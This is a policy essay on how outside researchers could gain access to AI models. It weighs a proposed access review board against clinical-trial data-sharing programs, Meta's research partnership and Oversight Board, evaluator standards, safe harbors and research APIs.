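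Meta's staff also recommended finishing the papers on the experiments first. They had told Wagner that the experiments were the least likely to find large effects, but the experiments were also the quickest to analyze, so the advice may have been innocent. Either way, the first headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for America's political troubles. Meta's Nick Clegg had wanted to release a statement on the findings before the papers appeared, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. Wagner thought the statement, once released, claimed more than the papers supported.

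The team had planned to publish in the summer of 2021, but the first four papers came out two years later, in July 2023. Ingram reports that sorting the data took much longer than the lead researchers expected and that the January 6 riot at the Capitol extended the project. A journal did not accept the paper on switching off accounts until March 2024, more than three years after the experiment.

According to the Annenberg School, the academics set their terms at the start, and the main one was that they would publish whatever they found without interference. Meta likewise said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full independence throughout. Times Higher Education reported that academics on the project thought it proved how valuable such data could be, but also that people involved warned against the model.

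This is not much of a rebuttal, and Wagner agrees with most of it. He told Hendrix that the academics could not have written these papers any other way. The academics had real control over the answers, but Meta mostly controlled the questions and the data. The 2022 proposal left publication terms open, and an access board could copy the academics' terms and make them a condition of every approval.

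Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, makes the more basic objection that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat the studies. Munger therefore argues that governments should compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects. The EU has already given researchers a legal right to some platform data. The point about speed applies at least as well to AI models. But a company that measures its own effects still chooses the methods, and outsiders would need some access to check its work.

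### Clinical trials with a company check

Medicine has better numbers, because two systems for sharing clinical trial data have each handled hundreds of requests. They share individual patients' records with identifying details removed. Researchers use the records to check a company's published results or to answer new questions by pooling several trials.

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com has taken requests for clinical trial data since 2013. By 2020 its members were 13 drug companies and four research funders, according to *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020). The site's *Review of Requests* describes three stages. First, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, checks that the proposal is complete and that the team includes a statistician. Then each sponsor (the company or funder behind the trial) checks the proposal. Finally, an independent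 panel reviews the science.

The sponsor may decline a proposal because the data don't exist, because patients never consented to such use, or because the proposal competes with the sponsor's own plans to publish. In exceptional circumstances, some sponsors can also refuse over a "competitive risk". They must give a reason, which the site publishes, but the panel never judges a proposal that a sponsor has declined. Researchers can't appeal the panel's decisions.

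The site's latest *Metrics*, from spring 2024, cover 757 proposals. Only 26 failed the early checks, two of them over a conflict of interest or competitive risk. Another 134 dropped out at that stage because the researchers withdrew or stopped replying. The panel approved 484 of the 575 proposals it decided, or 84%, and rejected the other 91 or told the researchers to resubmit. Officially, then, the independent panel turned away more than three times as many proposals as the early checks did, but some of the 134 may have given up after a discouraging exchange with a company. Others may just have lost interest.

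The companies had more influence over which trials researchers could request. Researchers could ask about trials that weren't on the site's list, and by September 2022 they had asked about roughly 1,790. The sponsors agreed to make about 41% of these available. GSK agreed to 216 of 303, while Astellas agreed to 10 of 99. The companies' products and contracts differ, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different attitudes to sharing.

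Approval didn't guarantee that researchers would get data or publish. Sixty-four approved projects ended before anyone signed the data agreement, and only 129 had led to a publication by 2024. The average wait for data fell from 200 days in 2018 to 139 in 2019. For proposals from 2021, the checks before panel review took an average of two months and the review took one.

The system may be shrinking. Roche helped found it, but *Autogene cevumeran with or without atezolizumab in advanced solid tumors*, a paper on a cancer trial, directs requests for Roche's data to Vivli, a newer platform. Vivli reported more than 800 approved proposals in its *2025 Progress Report* (2025).

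### Handing the decision to Yale

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project goes further, because Yale requires companies to give it full authority to approve or reject requests. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) describe this arrangement in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*; some of them worked for the companies that share data through Yale, so this is an insiders' account. Clinical researchers at Yale review each proposal without seeing who sent it. An outside committee of experts in clinical research and medical ethics helped write the rules. When Yale was deciding whether to share data, it also consulted regulators, companies and patients, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). The patients were in favor as long as nobody could identify them.

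The company also sees each proposal without the applicant's name. It checks whether the data exist and whether anyone is already doing similar work. If someone is, Yale tells the applicant, who can still go ahead. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com could refuse a proposal because of the same overlap.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research* (2023) says that Johnson & Johnson, Yale's main partner, has no say over researchers' manuscripts and can't restrict sharing "for any reason." The second claim is slightly overstated, because the company still decides whether it can supply a trial that isn't already on the platform. By August 2018, researchers had asked about 207 such trials, and 83 were unavailable, mostly because they were too recent, outside the agreed scope, or awaiting a regulator's approval.

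By that date Yale had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. It had approved 90, sent 36 back for revision and rejected none. Approvals reached 431 by January 2025, with 157 publications, according to Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). A year later the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* (2026) reported 215 publications from 166 projects, and more than 500 trials available.

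Of the first 82 projects to get data through Yale, researchers had abandoned 19 by 2018 because they were too busy or lacked the statistical skill to work on the secure platform. The platform also sometimes closed without warning and lost their work. Joseph Ross, who helps run Yale's data-sharing program, told Clinical Leader that many researchers had treated the data as an "extra" project. Yale now checks every year whether researchers are still working on their projects.

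Yale aims to decide within 30 days and to supply the data within 30 days of signing the contract, but preparing a trial's data for the first time can take far longer. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* describes a team that asked for data from three trials in May 2020, learned in March 2021 that it could now request them, and received them in October 2021.

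Companies pay all of Yale's costs, and they can leave. Medtronic, the first partner, shared data on a product for spinal surgery. Yale approved all four teams that asked for the data, but no more requests came after January 2014, and Medtronic withdrew the data in 2015. In January 2026 Yale's partners were Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue, a consumer-health company formerly part of Johnson & Johnson. In more than a decade, very few companies have let Yale make the final decision, while 13 joined the system that let them check requests first.

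### How much the company's role explains

| | ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com | Yale project |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Sponsor checks first, then an independent panel decides | Yale |
| Requests approved | 484 of 757 (2024) | 90 of the first 100 (2018); 431 in all (2025) |
| Unlisted trials that companies agreed to supply | 41% (2022) | 60% (2018) |
| Projects with a publication | 129 (2024) | 166 (2026) |

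The gap between Yale's 90% approval rate and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com's 64% is partly due to how they count proposals they send back. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com counts these as "rejected or advised to re-submit". Yale sends back a larger share of its proposals, but it keeps working with the researchers and usually approves the revised version. Yale also doesn't require a statistician, as ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com does, and neither difference is related to the company.

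A company that volunteers to give up the decision was probably already more willing to share, so Johnson & Johnson might have approved nearly everything under the other system too. This willingness could also explain why it agreed to supply more of the unlisted trials.

The two programs had similar publication rates. About 27% of the projects approved through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com had led to a publication. Yale had 157 publications in January 2025. If each project that published produced about 1.3 publications, as in the 2026 figures, these came from about 121 projects, or 28% of those approved. Once researchers have the data, finishing seems to depend on whether they have the time, skill and software, and changing who decides on access won't help much with that.

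The best evidence on the company's role comes from *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2023). The team sent the same proposal to 16 companies, asking for data from 91 cancer trials that the companies had confirmed were eligible for sharing. They got data from 70 trials, after a median wait of 123 days. For 11 of the other 21, the company objected to the statistical plan or said the study would repeat public information, and it made that decision without an independent panel. Companies refused data from eight more because regulatory work was continuing or because rights to the data were shared or had been sold, and they gave no reason for the remaining two.

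An independent panel could have changed the outcome for at most about one trial in seven (the 11, plus the two without a reason). It would probably have changed fewer, since independent panels also reject requests over weak statistics. The eight refusals over regulation and ownership would have happened under any system. Two companies supplied everything the team asked for, with none of the key data removed. Hopkins and colleagues credit those companies' independent panels, clear procedures and sensible privacy rules, but two companies are too few to tell which of these mattered.

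Some approved researchers also got incomplete data. In 18 of the 70 packages, the company had removed or blurred some outcomes, such as rare side effects. An AI developer could do much the same by supplying a model with its safeguards still on.

The company's role seems to matter most before and after the decision a board would make. Companies decide what is on the list, how long the checks take and how complete the data are. Facebook was an extreme case because it had no vote on who won the grants but still delayed everyone for most of a year.

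Outside pressure probably explains some of the difference between medicine and social media. Drug companies' trade associations had promised in 2013 to share trial data, and Yale's leaders told the National Academy of Medicine that rules from American and European regulators had helped them. Regulators had also already seen much of the data, so a company had less to hide. Facebook faced a scandal in 2018, but it had made no comparable promise.

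### How a model differs from a dataset

Most of the cost of sharing a trial dataset comes at the beginning, when the company removes identifying details and organizes the files. Sharing the same trial with another researcher costs much less, although Johnson & Johnson still pays for the secure platform. A model, by contrast, costs money every time somebody uses it. This expense would be small for the privacy study described earlier, but giving a researcher access to an unreleased model's internals might require the developer to reserve expensive hardware and an engineer for months.

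The costs also continue after the study. Yale lets researchers return to the data for five years to answer questions about their papers. Storing a model's weights for that long would cost a developer fairly little, but it would also have to keep the software and hardware to run them, long after customers had stopped using the model. An access board should settle who pays for this before it approves a study, or the developer will have a good excuse to retire the model early.

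Yale can hide an applicant's name from Johnson & Johnson, and the company has little reason to watch the analysis. But when a researcher uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can read every prompt as it arrives. It might work out which flaw the study is about and fix it before the paper comes out. Users would benefit, but readers might conclude the flaw had never been serious. The developer could also give researchers a better-behaved version of the model than its customers get.

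The data Facebook shared was missing users, but it was a fixed file, so an outsider could later find the error by comparing numbers. If a developer changes a model and deletes the old version, nobody can go back and check. The developer could keep old versions available and let a third party, such as a university, hold the full record of prompts. The developer's staff would then see only the exchanges that an automated system flagged as dangerous.

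They do need to see those, because a model can do more harm than trial data in the wrong hands. The main danger with trial data is that somebody identifies a patient. Secure platforms reduce that risk by letting researchers take out their results but not the data, and Ross and colleagues had heard of no case of anyone passing data on. With a model, the results themselves may be dangerous. A researcher who tests hacking skills on the developer's own machines could leave with a working attack that would harm people unconnected to the study, even though the weights never left them.

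This makes a developer's right to refuse on security grounds easier to defend than a drug company's right to refuse over competition. It also means someone has to inspect what researchers take away, and that person will see the findings before publication. If the inspector works for the developer, the developer regains some of the control over findings that the academics in the Meta studies kept. A security expert chosen by the board would be a better inspector.

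Medicine's timetable doesn't suit AI models either. Johnson & Johnson shares a trial's data 18 months after the trial ends, so that its own researchers can publish first. A drug tested in the trial may stay on the market for decades, so a late study of it is still useful. But most of an AI model's users will probably have moved to a newer one within 18 months of its release.

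## Whether case-by-case decisions produce community norms

Even if a board judged requests well, its decisions would help only applicants unless others could learn from them. Liang and colleagues expected norms to "emerge through a series of these decisions" but did not explain how.

### How a decision could become a norm

Suppose the board recommends giving token probabilities to the researcher in the invented privacy study. It publishes its reasoning that she can't tell memorized addresses from guessed ones without the probabilities, and that the developer can close her account at any time. A few months later, someone at another university asks for token probabilities to look for memorized medical records. The new panel reads the first decision and either follows it or explains why this case is different, perhaps because the model is still unreleased.

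After a few more requests like this, applicants start asking for what earlier panels approved, and developers set up suitable accounts before anyone asks. Outsiders eventually come to expect developers to grant this access, so if one refuses token probabilities for a privacy study, journalists ask why.

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri counts such a pattern as a social norm if enough people know the rule behind it and prefer to follow it on certain conditions. Their preference must depend on believing that enough others follow the rule, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. Someone who would act the same way whatever others did or thought is following a habit or a personal conviction.

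By this test, developers that share token probabilities because they lose almost nothing by doing so aren't following a norm. OpenAI gave researchers some of these probabilities in 2024 but doesn't provide them for GPT-5, so it probably shared them earlier only because it was convenient. There would be a norm if a developer that wanted to withhold the probabilities provided them anyway, because its rivals did and researchers would blame it for refusing. A long list of easy approvals is therefore weak evidence of a norm, and cases where the developer would rather refuse are more informative.

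The small number of leading developers makes it harder to predict whether a norm will form. They can easily watch one another, which should help. But if there are five of them and one stops cooperating, the other four have much less reason to believe that enough others still follow the norm.

### Where the process could fail

If the board kept its reasons secret, later panels would have little to follow. A panel that knows only that the board approved request 12 can't tell whether the reason was the applicant's reputation or the low risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, but the argument applies to access decisions too.

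A developer that often departs from the board's advice would do more damage. In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people divide money with a stranger after hearing what other participants had done or thought was right. When the two conflicted, people were influenced more by what others had done. Developers would learn what other people think they should do from the board's recommendations, and what other developers do from published refusals. The 2022 proposal relies on publicity to restrain developers, but if most of them refuse, they could learn from the same publicity that refusing is normal.

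Nobody can form expectations without knowing what happened after a recommendation. Appeals Centre Europe rules on disputes between social media users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms have to engage with it in good faith but don't have to carry out its rulings. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), 18 months after accepting its first disputes it was still pressing platforms to report consistently whether they had carried out its rulings. An access board should make this reporting a condition of taking part.

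Separate boards for separate developers could also set conflicting precedents. OpenAI's board might treat fine-tuning as routine while Anthropic's treated it as exceptional, and each developer could cite its own board's decisions. Asking researchers to link proposals they had sent to several developers, as the 2022 plan did, would help with those proposals but wouldn't create a shared body of decisions for everyone else.

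### How many requests a board would need

A board may also see too few similar requests to produce norms. Suppose it sorts requests by four types of access (prompting, token probabilities, fine-tuning and hosted weights), four purposes (privacy, bias, safeguards and dangerous abilities), three levels of trust in the applicant and three levels of risk. That gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 kinds of request.

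If each request is equally likely to be of any kind, the expected share of the *K* kinds that have no precedent after *n* requests is

(1 − 1/*K*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 144 kinds of request and 100 requests, about half the kinds (49.8%) would have no precedent, and only about 15% would have two or more. A single precedent may be unreliable because two panels often disagree about the same proposal. The decision may have depended on who happened to review the request, and later panels that followed it would repeat that accident.

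The board would have to decide 430 requests to reduce the share of kinds of request without a precedent to 5%. At the rate assumed earlier, 200 requests a year, that would take more than two years, and by then many of the early decisions would concern models that hardly anyone uses. If four developers each had their own board and the 100 requests were split equally, 84% of the kinds would have no precedent at any given board.

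Real requests would cluster, because researchers read the same papers, worry about the same problems and apply for access they think they can get. Appeals to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts on Meta's platforms, also cluster. Five policy areas accounted for 81% of users' appeals to restore content in 2024, according to the board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Suppose that 14 of the 144 kinds attract 80% of the requests to an access board, and the remaining 130 share the rest equally. After 100 requests, the next one would have an 83% chance of matching a precedent, compared with 50% if requests were spread evenly across all kinds. But about 77% of the kinds would still have no precedent. The board would know how to handle a request to prompt a public model to measure bias, but would have much less guidance when a little-known researcher first asked to fine-tune an unreleased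 model to test for dangerous abilities.

Panels don't always need an exact match, though. Suppose a panel approves fine-tuning for a privacy study with a medium level of risk, by an applicant with a medium level of trust. That decision also supports approving privacy studies that need the same or weaker access, come from applicants the board trusts at least as much, and are no riskier. Three types of access, two levels of trust and two levels of risk meet those conditions, so one decision gives guidance on 12 of the 144 kinds. This works only if the published reasons show that trust and risk decided the case, rather than something incidental, such as whether the developer had an engineer available that month.

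Two of Liang and colleagues' aims, tailoring decisions to each case and developing community norms, are in tension. The more closely a decision fits a particular researcher, model and time, the less the next panel can learn from it. If the board also distinguished ten models, it would have 1,440 kinds of request.

General guidelines would help most with the rare kinds of request. For example, a board could announce that it will approve requests to prompt any model on public sale unless the applicant is in the lowest trust category or the study is in the highest risk category. That would settle 16 of the 144 kinds before the first request arrived. The guideline might be wrong, since the board would have written it before seeing any cases. Panels should therefore be able to depart from it if they explain why, and the board should revise it when the same explanations start to recur.

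### What to publish, and when

The 2022 proposal favored openness by default. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), similarly advises people who evaluate AI models to share enough for others to judge the quality of an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. An access board could often publish less, because later panels need to know why the board approved a study rather than how to carry it out.

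There are good reasons to keep some details private. A rival laboratory could copy an idea from a proposal and publish first, which would hurt rejected applicants most because they would lose the idea without getting access. A full account of why fine-tuning a model is dangerous might help someone do it. The developer may also have to reveal an unannounced model or a cost that its competitors would like to know.

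Secrecy also makes decisions harder to evaluate. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October 2026 assessment had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers know what METR concluded but can't judge whether they would have read the evidence the same way. A panel that relied on a heavily redacted decision would have the same problem.

A workable rule would separate the board's reasons from the details of the study.

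| What the board publishes | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of access, general purpose, levels of trust and risk, the recommendation and its reasons | 30 days after the recommendation | Names, methods and the specific research idea |
| The developer's decision and reasons, or "no answer" | The same day | Details that would help an attacker, and trade secrets |
| Full proposal, reviews and the applicant's name | When the study appears, or after a year | Rejected proposals, unless the applicant agrees |
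| Redacted passages | After a yearly check | Whatever would still cause harm |

The 30-day limit applies even if the developer hasn't replied, so a developer can't keep a recommendation secret by ignoring it. For every redaction, the board would state the ground and whether its recommendation depended on the missing material. The board's security expert would confirm any security ground. The board could refer to a secret model as "an unreleased model" instead of naming it.

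Reviewers need protection because an academic who criticizes a proposal may later need a favor from its author. The board could publish which stakeholder groups were on the panel and any dissent, but not who wrote each review. This wouldn't hide the developer's reviewer, since everyone would know who employs them, but that seems acceptable because the developer has to answer for its position anyway.

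A rule that later panels could rely only on published reasons would also encourage the board to write its reasons down. A member who wanted a decision to guide future ones would have to argue for publishing the reasons behind it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the best available test of whether decisions in single cases change a company's general practice. Facebook, now Meta, announced the board in 2018, and it began work in 2020, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures. They choose cases from users' appeals, and Meta has to carry out their decisions on individual posts. They also make recommendations about Meta's general rules, which Meta can reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

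The Oversight Board has several advantages over the access board proposed in 2022. Its rulings on single cases bind Meta, it publishes its reasons, and it has a data team that asks Meta for proof of changes. It is also well funded, and in 2024 Meta added $30 million to the trust that supports it. If case-by-case decisions didn't change Meta's practice under these conditions, decisions from a board that only gives advice would be unlikely to change a developer's practice.

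The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65 cases, Meta reversed its original decision after the board selected the case but before it ruled. Liang and colleagues hoped that deliberation would sometimes change a developer's decision, and here selecting a case was often enough. The Oversight Board can also choose cases that raise a general question, whereas an access board would have to answer every applicant. An access board could still reserve its longest explanations for new kinds of requests.

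The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists case numbers as high as 40 for 2026, though the board's annual report doesn't give a running total of decisions. One recent decision covers five posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs, which the users had applied to themselves or meant positively. Similar cases therefore recur, even though the board takes few.

According to the newest count, from Meta, the company had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. This is a generous way to count, because Meta could explore a recommendation and then drop it.

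The Oversight Board's headline figure for August 2025 was 74% of 317 recommendations, which included work in progress and things Meta said it was already doing. The board's breakdown is more informative than MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, which didn't separate these categories and reported that Meta had implemented about 75% of the recommendations.

| Status on August 18, 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
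|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

Of the 315 recommendations in the breakdown, outsiders could confirm full implementation for about a fifth and at least partial implementation for about a third. The true shares are probably higher, because Meta may have carried out some of the 47 unproven recommendations, and they should rise as Meta finishes work in progress. The number confirmed as fully implemented grew by 15 from the previous annual report. But some work is slow. Of 30 entries on enforcement that Meta tracked in the second half of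 2025, it listed seven as complete, 13 as in progress, nine as long term and one as having no further updates.

One case did lead to a rule that affected thousands of other posts. In 2022 the Oversight Board considered content showing the sexual assault of a woman in India, and recommended an exception for some posts that raise awareness of such abuse. In the three months from December 2024, Facebook and Instagram users posted more than 15,000 pieces of content that met the new criteria, including some that Meta would previously have removed. This is the process Liang and colleagues had in mind, though it took about two years and needed an explicit recommendation rather than a series of similar decisions.

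Some of the largest changes came from policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request from the Oversight Board on general issues, rather than from disputed posts. One such opinion led Meta to relax its near-total ban on the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") when users applied it to people Meta had designated as dangerous. Meta had removed more content for that word than for any other. The board's data team found that daily posts containing the word rose by 19.5% after the change, though events in the Middle East may explain part of the increase.

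The Oversight Board's rulings on AI-generated content are the clearest example of a series of cases. After the board's decision about an altered video of Joe Biden, Meta began labeling AI-made content in May 2024. The board later ruled on a fake celebrity endorsement, and in 2026 it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a sexualized video impersonating a woman. Constantin (2026) reports in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that in September the board told Meta to take down two more deepfakes, one of a local politician in Scotland and one of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations. After more than two years of decisions, Meta's rules had changed, but the board still thought they were inadequate. AI video also improved greatly in that time, so rules that were reasonable in 2024 may have failed by 2026.

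By Bicchieri's test, responding to the board's recommendations may have become a norm for Meta. Meta says it responds publicly to every recommendation, and people would notice if it stopped. But Meta also promised to respond, so it may only be keeping that promise. There is no comparable expectation that it will accept the recommendations. The board hears only cases about Meta, so its decisions are poor evidence that norms spread between companies. Turner calls the board a potential "industry-wide resource", but was writing for Meta.

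### Norms that people write directly

On June 2, 2022, 16 days after the board proposal, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs tried a quicker method by publishing joint principles for companies that deploy language models. Under the principles, which appear in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), companies should prohibit harmful uses and enforce the ban, for instance with content filters or by approving applications in advance. They should also test their models, document known weaknesses, seek views from a broad range of people, publish what they learn about safety and misuse, and ensure good working conditions for people who review model outputs.

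Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive statements but did not commit in them to follow the principles. The document had no deadlines, checks or penalties, and it didn't cover researchers' requests for access. Companies that sell language models now commonly publish usage policies, but they have legal and commercial reasons to do so, so it is hard to attribute the practice to the principles. The three companies that issued the principles expected their recommendations to "change significantly over time".

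Liang also contributed a statement that welcomed the principles as a first step but asked for more voices from academia, industry and civil society. Liang wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. This is a fair criticism of principles that three developers wrote for developers. But the developers had a joint text within weeks of the board proposal, while the board never got started.

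AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, is more demanding. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being evaluated must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that company or a direct competitor.

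A shared checklist lets readers compare evaluations, which they can't easily do when every group describes its independence in its own words. The forum's September 2026 letter links to work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. This is weak evidence of a wider norm, because Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR staff helped write the standard. The evidence would be stronger if an evaluator with no part in AEF-1 followed it under pressure from others, or if a developer accepted terms it disliked because AEF-1 required them.

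The standard also has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the employment question covers only current jobs, so someone who left the company last month or has an offer from it can answer "no". The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "no". METR doesn't seem to have hidden this, since Bak-Coleman's link for it leads to METR's own disclosures, but a reader who read only the checklist would have missed it.

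Another gap is that the rule on control applies only to the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the assessment. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter about individuals, allowing someone with ties to a competing company to discuss a medical guideline but not to vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

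Written standards can also multiply. On September 30, 2026, Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by developers and report publicly on whether those claims hold. Apollo hopes others will adopt the design and notes that some AI companies have published their own principles. If every evaluator and developer follows its own document, outsiders can't expect a common pattern, just as they couldn't if every developer had its own review board.

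The job talks at METR are the kind of concrete case that Liang and colleagues thought would produce norms. They exposed a question missing from AEF-1, but people could notice the gap only because the checklist already existed. An access board could likewise start with a few pages of guidelines and revise them every six months in light of its published decisions. All participating developers would use the same guidelines and would have 60 days to respond publicly to each proposed change, as Meta does.

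## Opening access without a review board

A review board needs developers to join, members to serve and somebody to pay for it, and nobody seems to have brought these together. Researchers could get some of a board's benefits in other ways. A developer can promise not to punish researchers, let universities approve them, or publish a model's weights. A government can also give researchers a legal right to access.

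### Safe harbors

Anyone with an account can prompt a public model, but in 2024 the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A researcher who did this anyway could lose the account or even be sued. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies protect good-faith research from both.

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its published rules. It treats their testing as authorized under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and gives up claims under the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company makes it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and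 it restores any that it wrongly suspended. It also promises not to restrict research because it goes against the company's interests.

In return, researchers test only the systems the company has opened to testing. They report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, and don't disrupt the service or harm its users. They must not deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

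Read literally, this privacy rule would require the researcher in the hypothetical privacy study to stop at the first real email address she found, even though her study involves collecting thousands of responses and counting the real addresses in them. A review board could approve an exception in advance, on the condition that she publish only totals, so she wouldn't have to hope the company would excuse her later.

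The best argument for a safe harbor is that it depends on what researchers do rather than who they are. A student with no connections gets the same protection as a well-known professor, and can start work without waiting for anyone to read a proposal. A safe harbor might also change what people study. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers who fear suspension may choose milder attacks, or wait to see what happens to others. Criminals have less reason to care about the terms of service, so the existing rules may deter researchers more than criminals.

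A company without a review board still has to tell researchers from attackers. It can have someone approve researchers in advance, or let them appeal after a suspension. Longpre and colleagues want companies to publish their access criteria, respond within a set time and give reasons, ideally with independent reviewers for appeals. They think it matters most that the company not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge it.

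Hearing these appeals may be the easiest useful job for a review board. It could look at a record of what the researcher did, instead of predicting what an applicant might do. Developers could also make its rulings binding with little risk, because restoring an ordinary account gives the researcher only the access that other customers have.

A company can't promise immunity from criminal law, however, and producing certain images is a crime in some countries whatever the purpose. A safe harbor also doesn't give researchers any new access. The privacy researcher could prompt the model without worrying about losing her account, but she wouldn't get token probabilities or a way to search the training data.

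### What companies have adopted

The 2024 paper surveyed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process, but only Google and Inflection gave users reasons for enforcement actions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest work, Midjourney most often. An appeals process evidently doesn't stop a company from suspending researchers. The legal safe harbors that companies did have mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as unauthorized access to accounts.

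The survey covered GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models that are now old, so it can't describe company policies in 2026. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI read an early draft and, before the paper was published, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". They thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous.

Progress after that seems slow. In February 2025 Klyman and colleagues wrote that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, though their comparison of companies came from the 2024 paper. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* still urged developers to post explicit testing permissions and promises not to retaliate on their websites. Developers could do this without waiting for a law.

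That same month HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with outside security testers, offered a standard safe harbor that any of them could adopt (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). It builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop charging good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Research counts as good faith if its findings are used mainly to make the AI system or its users safer. Demanding payment for findings or copying the system to build a competing product may break the rules. The safe harbor covers only the adopter's own systems, so a company that builds a product on somebody else's model can't authorize tests of that model.

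It isn't clear that any leading AI developer has adopted HackerOne's text. The promises cost little money, so companies are probably reluctant because they would lose the freedom to decide each case as they like.

### Trusted intermediaries

A developer that doesn't want to judge researchers could let a university, public agency or nonprofit do it. Longpre and colleagues suggested a trial through the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a government program that was already passing on free credits from AI developers in 2024. The developer would give each partner organization its own API keys, and the partner would decide which researchers could use them. The developer could trace all use to the partner, which would be responsible for any misuse.

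Having universities review applicants would spread the work widely. OpenAI's academic program drew more than 13,000 applications, but if 100 universities shared them equally, each would review about 130. A university can also check whether an applicant works there and has the training to do the study. Universities have played similar roles in other fields. The University of Michigan acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data, and Yale decides who may see Johnson & Johnson's trial data.

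But a company could choose only a few partners and leave out those more critical of it. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted NAIRR to help pick the partners, including universities abroad and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. Even then, the developer would decide what each key allowed, so a university couldn't approve fine-tuning if its key allowed only prompts.

Making universities responsible for misuse could also make them too cautious. A university gains little from one more study of how to break safeguards, but gets the blame if the researcher is careless. Suppose it has 50 approved researchers, each with a 1% chance per year of doing something that leads the developer to cancel the university's only key. The chance that all 50 lose access within a year would be about 40%. A sensible administrator would then turn down the riskiest studies, which may be the ones most worth doing. Giving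 each researcher a separate key under the university's account would help, because the developer could cancel one without affecting the others.

People outside universities would need a different sponsor. The artist who found Midjourney reproducing copyrighted work might not have had one. A review board could sponsor such people, hear appeals from researchers whose universities refused them, and write common criteria so that the same study doesn't pass at one university and fail at another.

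### A research API

Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed a separate API for researchers, with independent third-party review. An ordinary API offers customers a standard set of features, but a research API could turn on different features for each project. For example, a privacy researcher could get token probabilities, while another researcher could get access to fine-tuning.

Longpre and colleagues list other things that researchers often need, including a version of the model that doesn't change during the study and access to the base model. The base model is the model before its developer trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so researchers can use it to see what that training changed.

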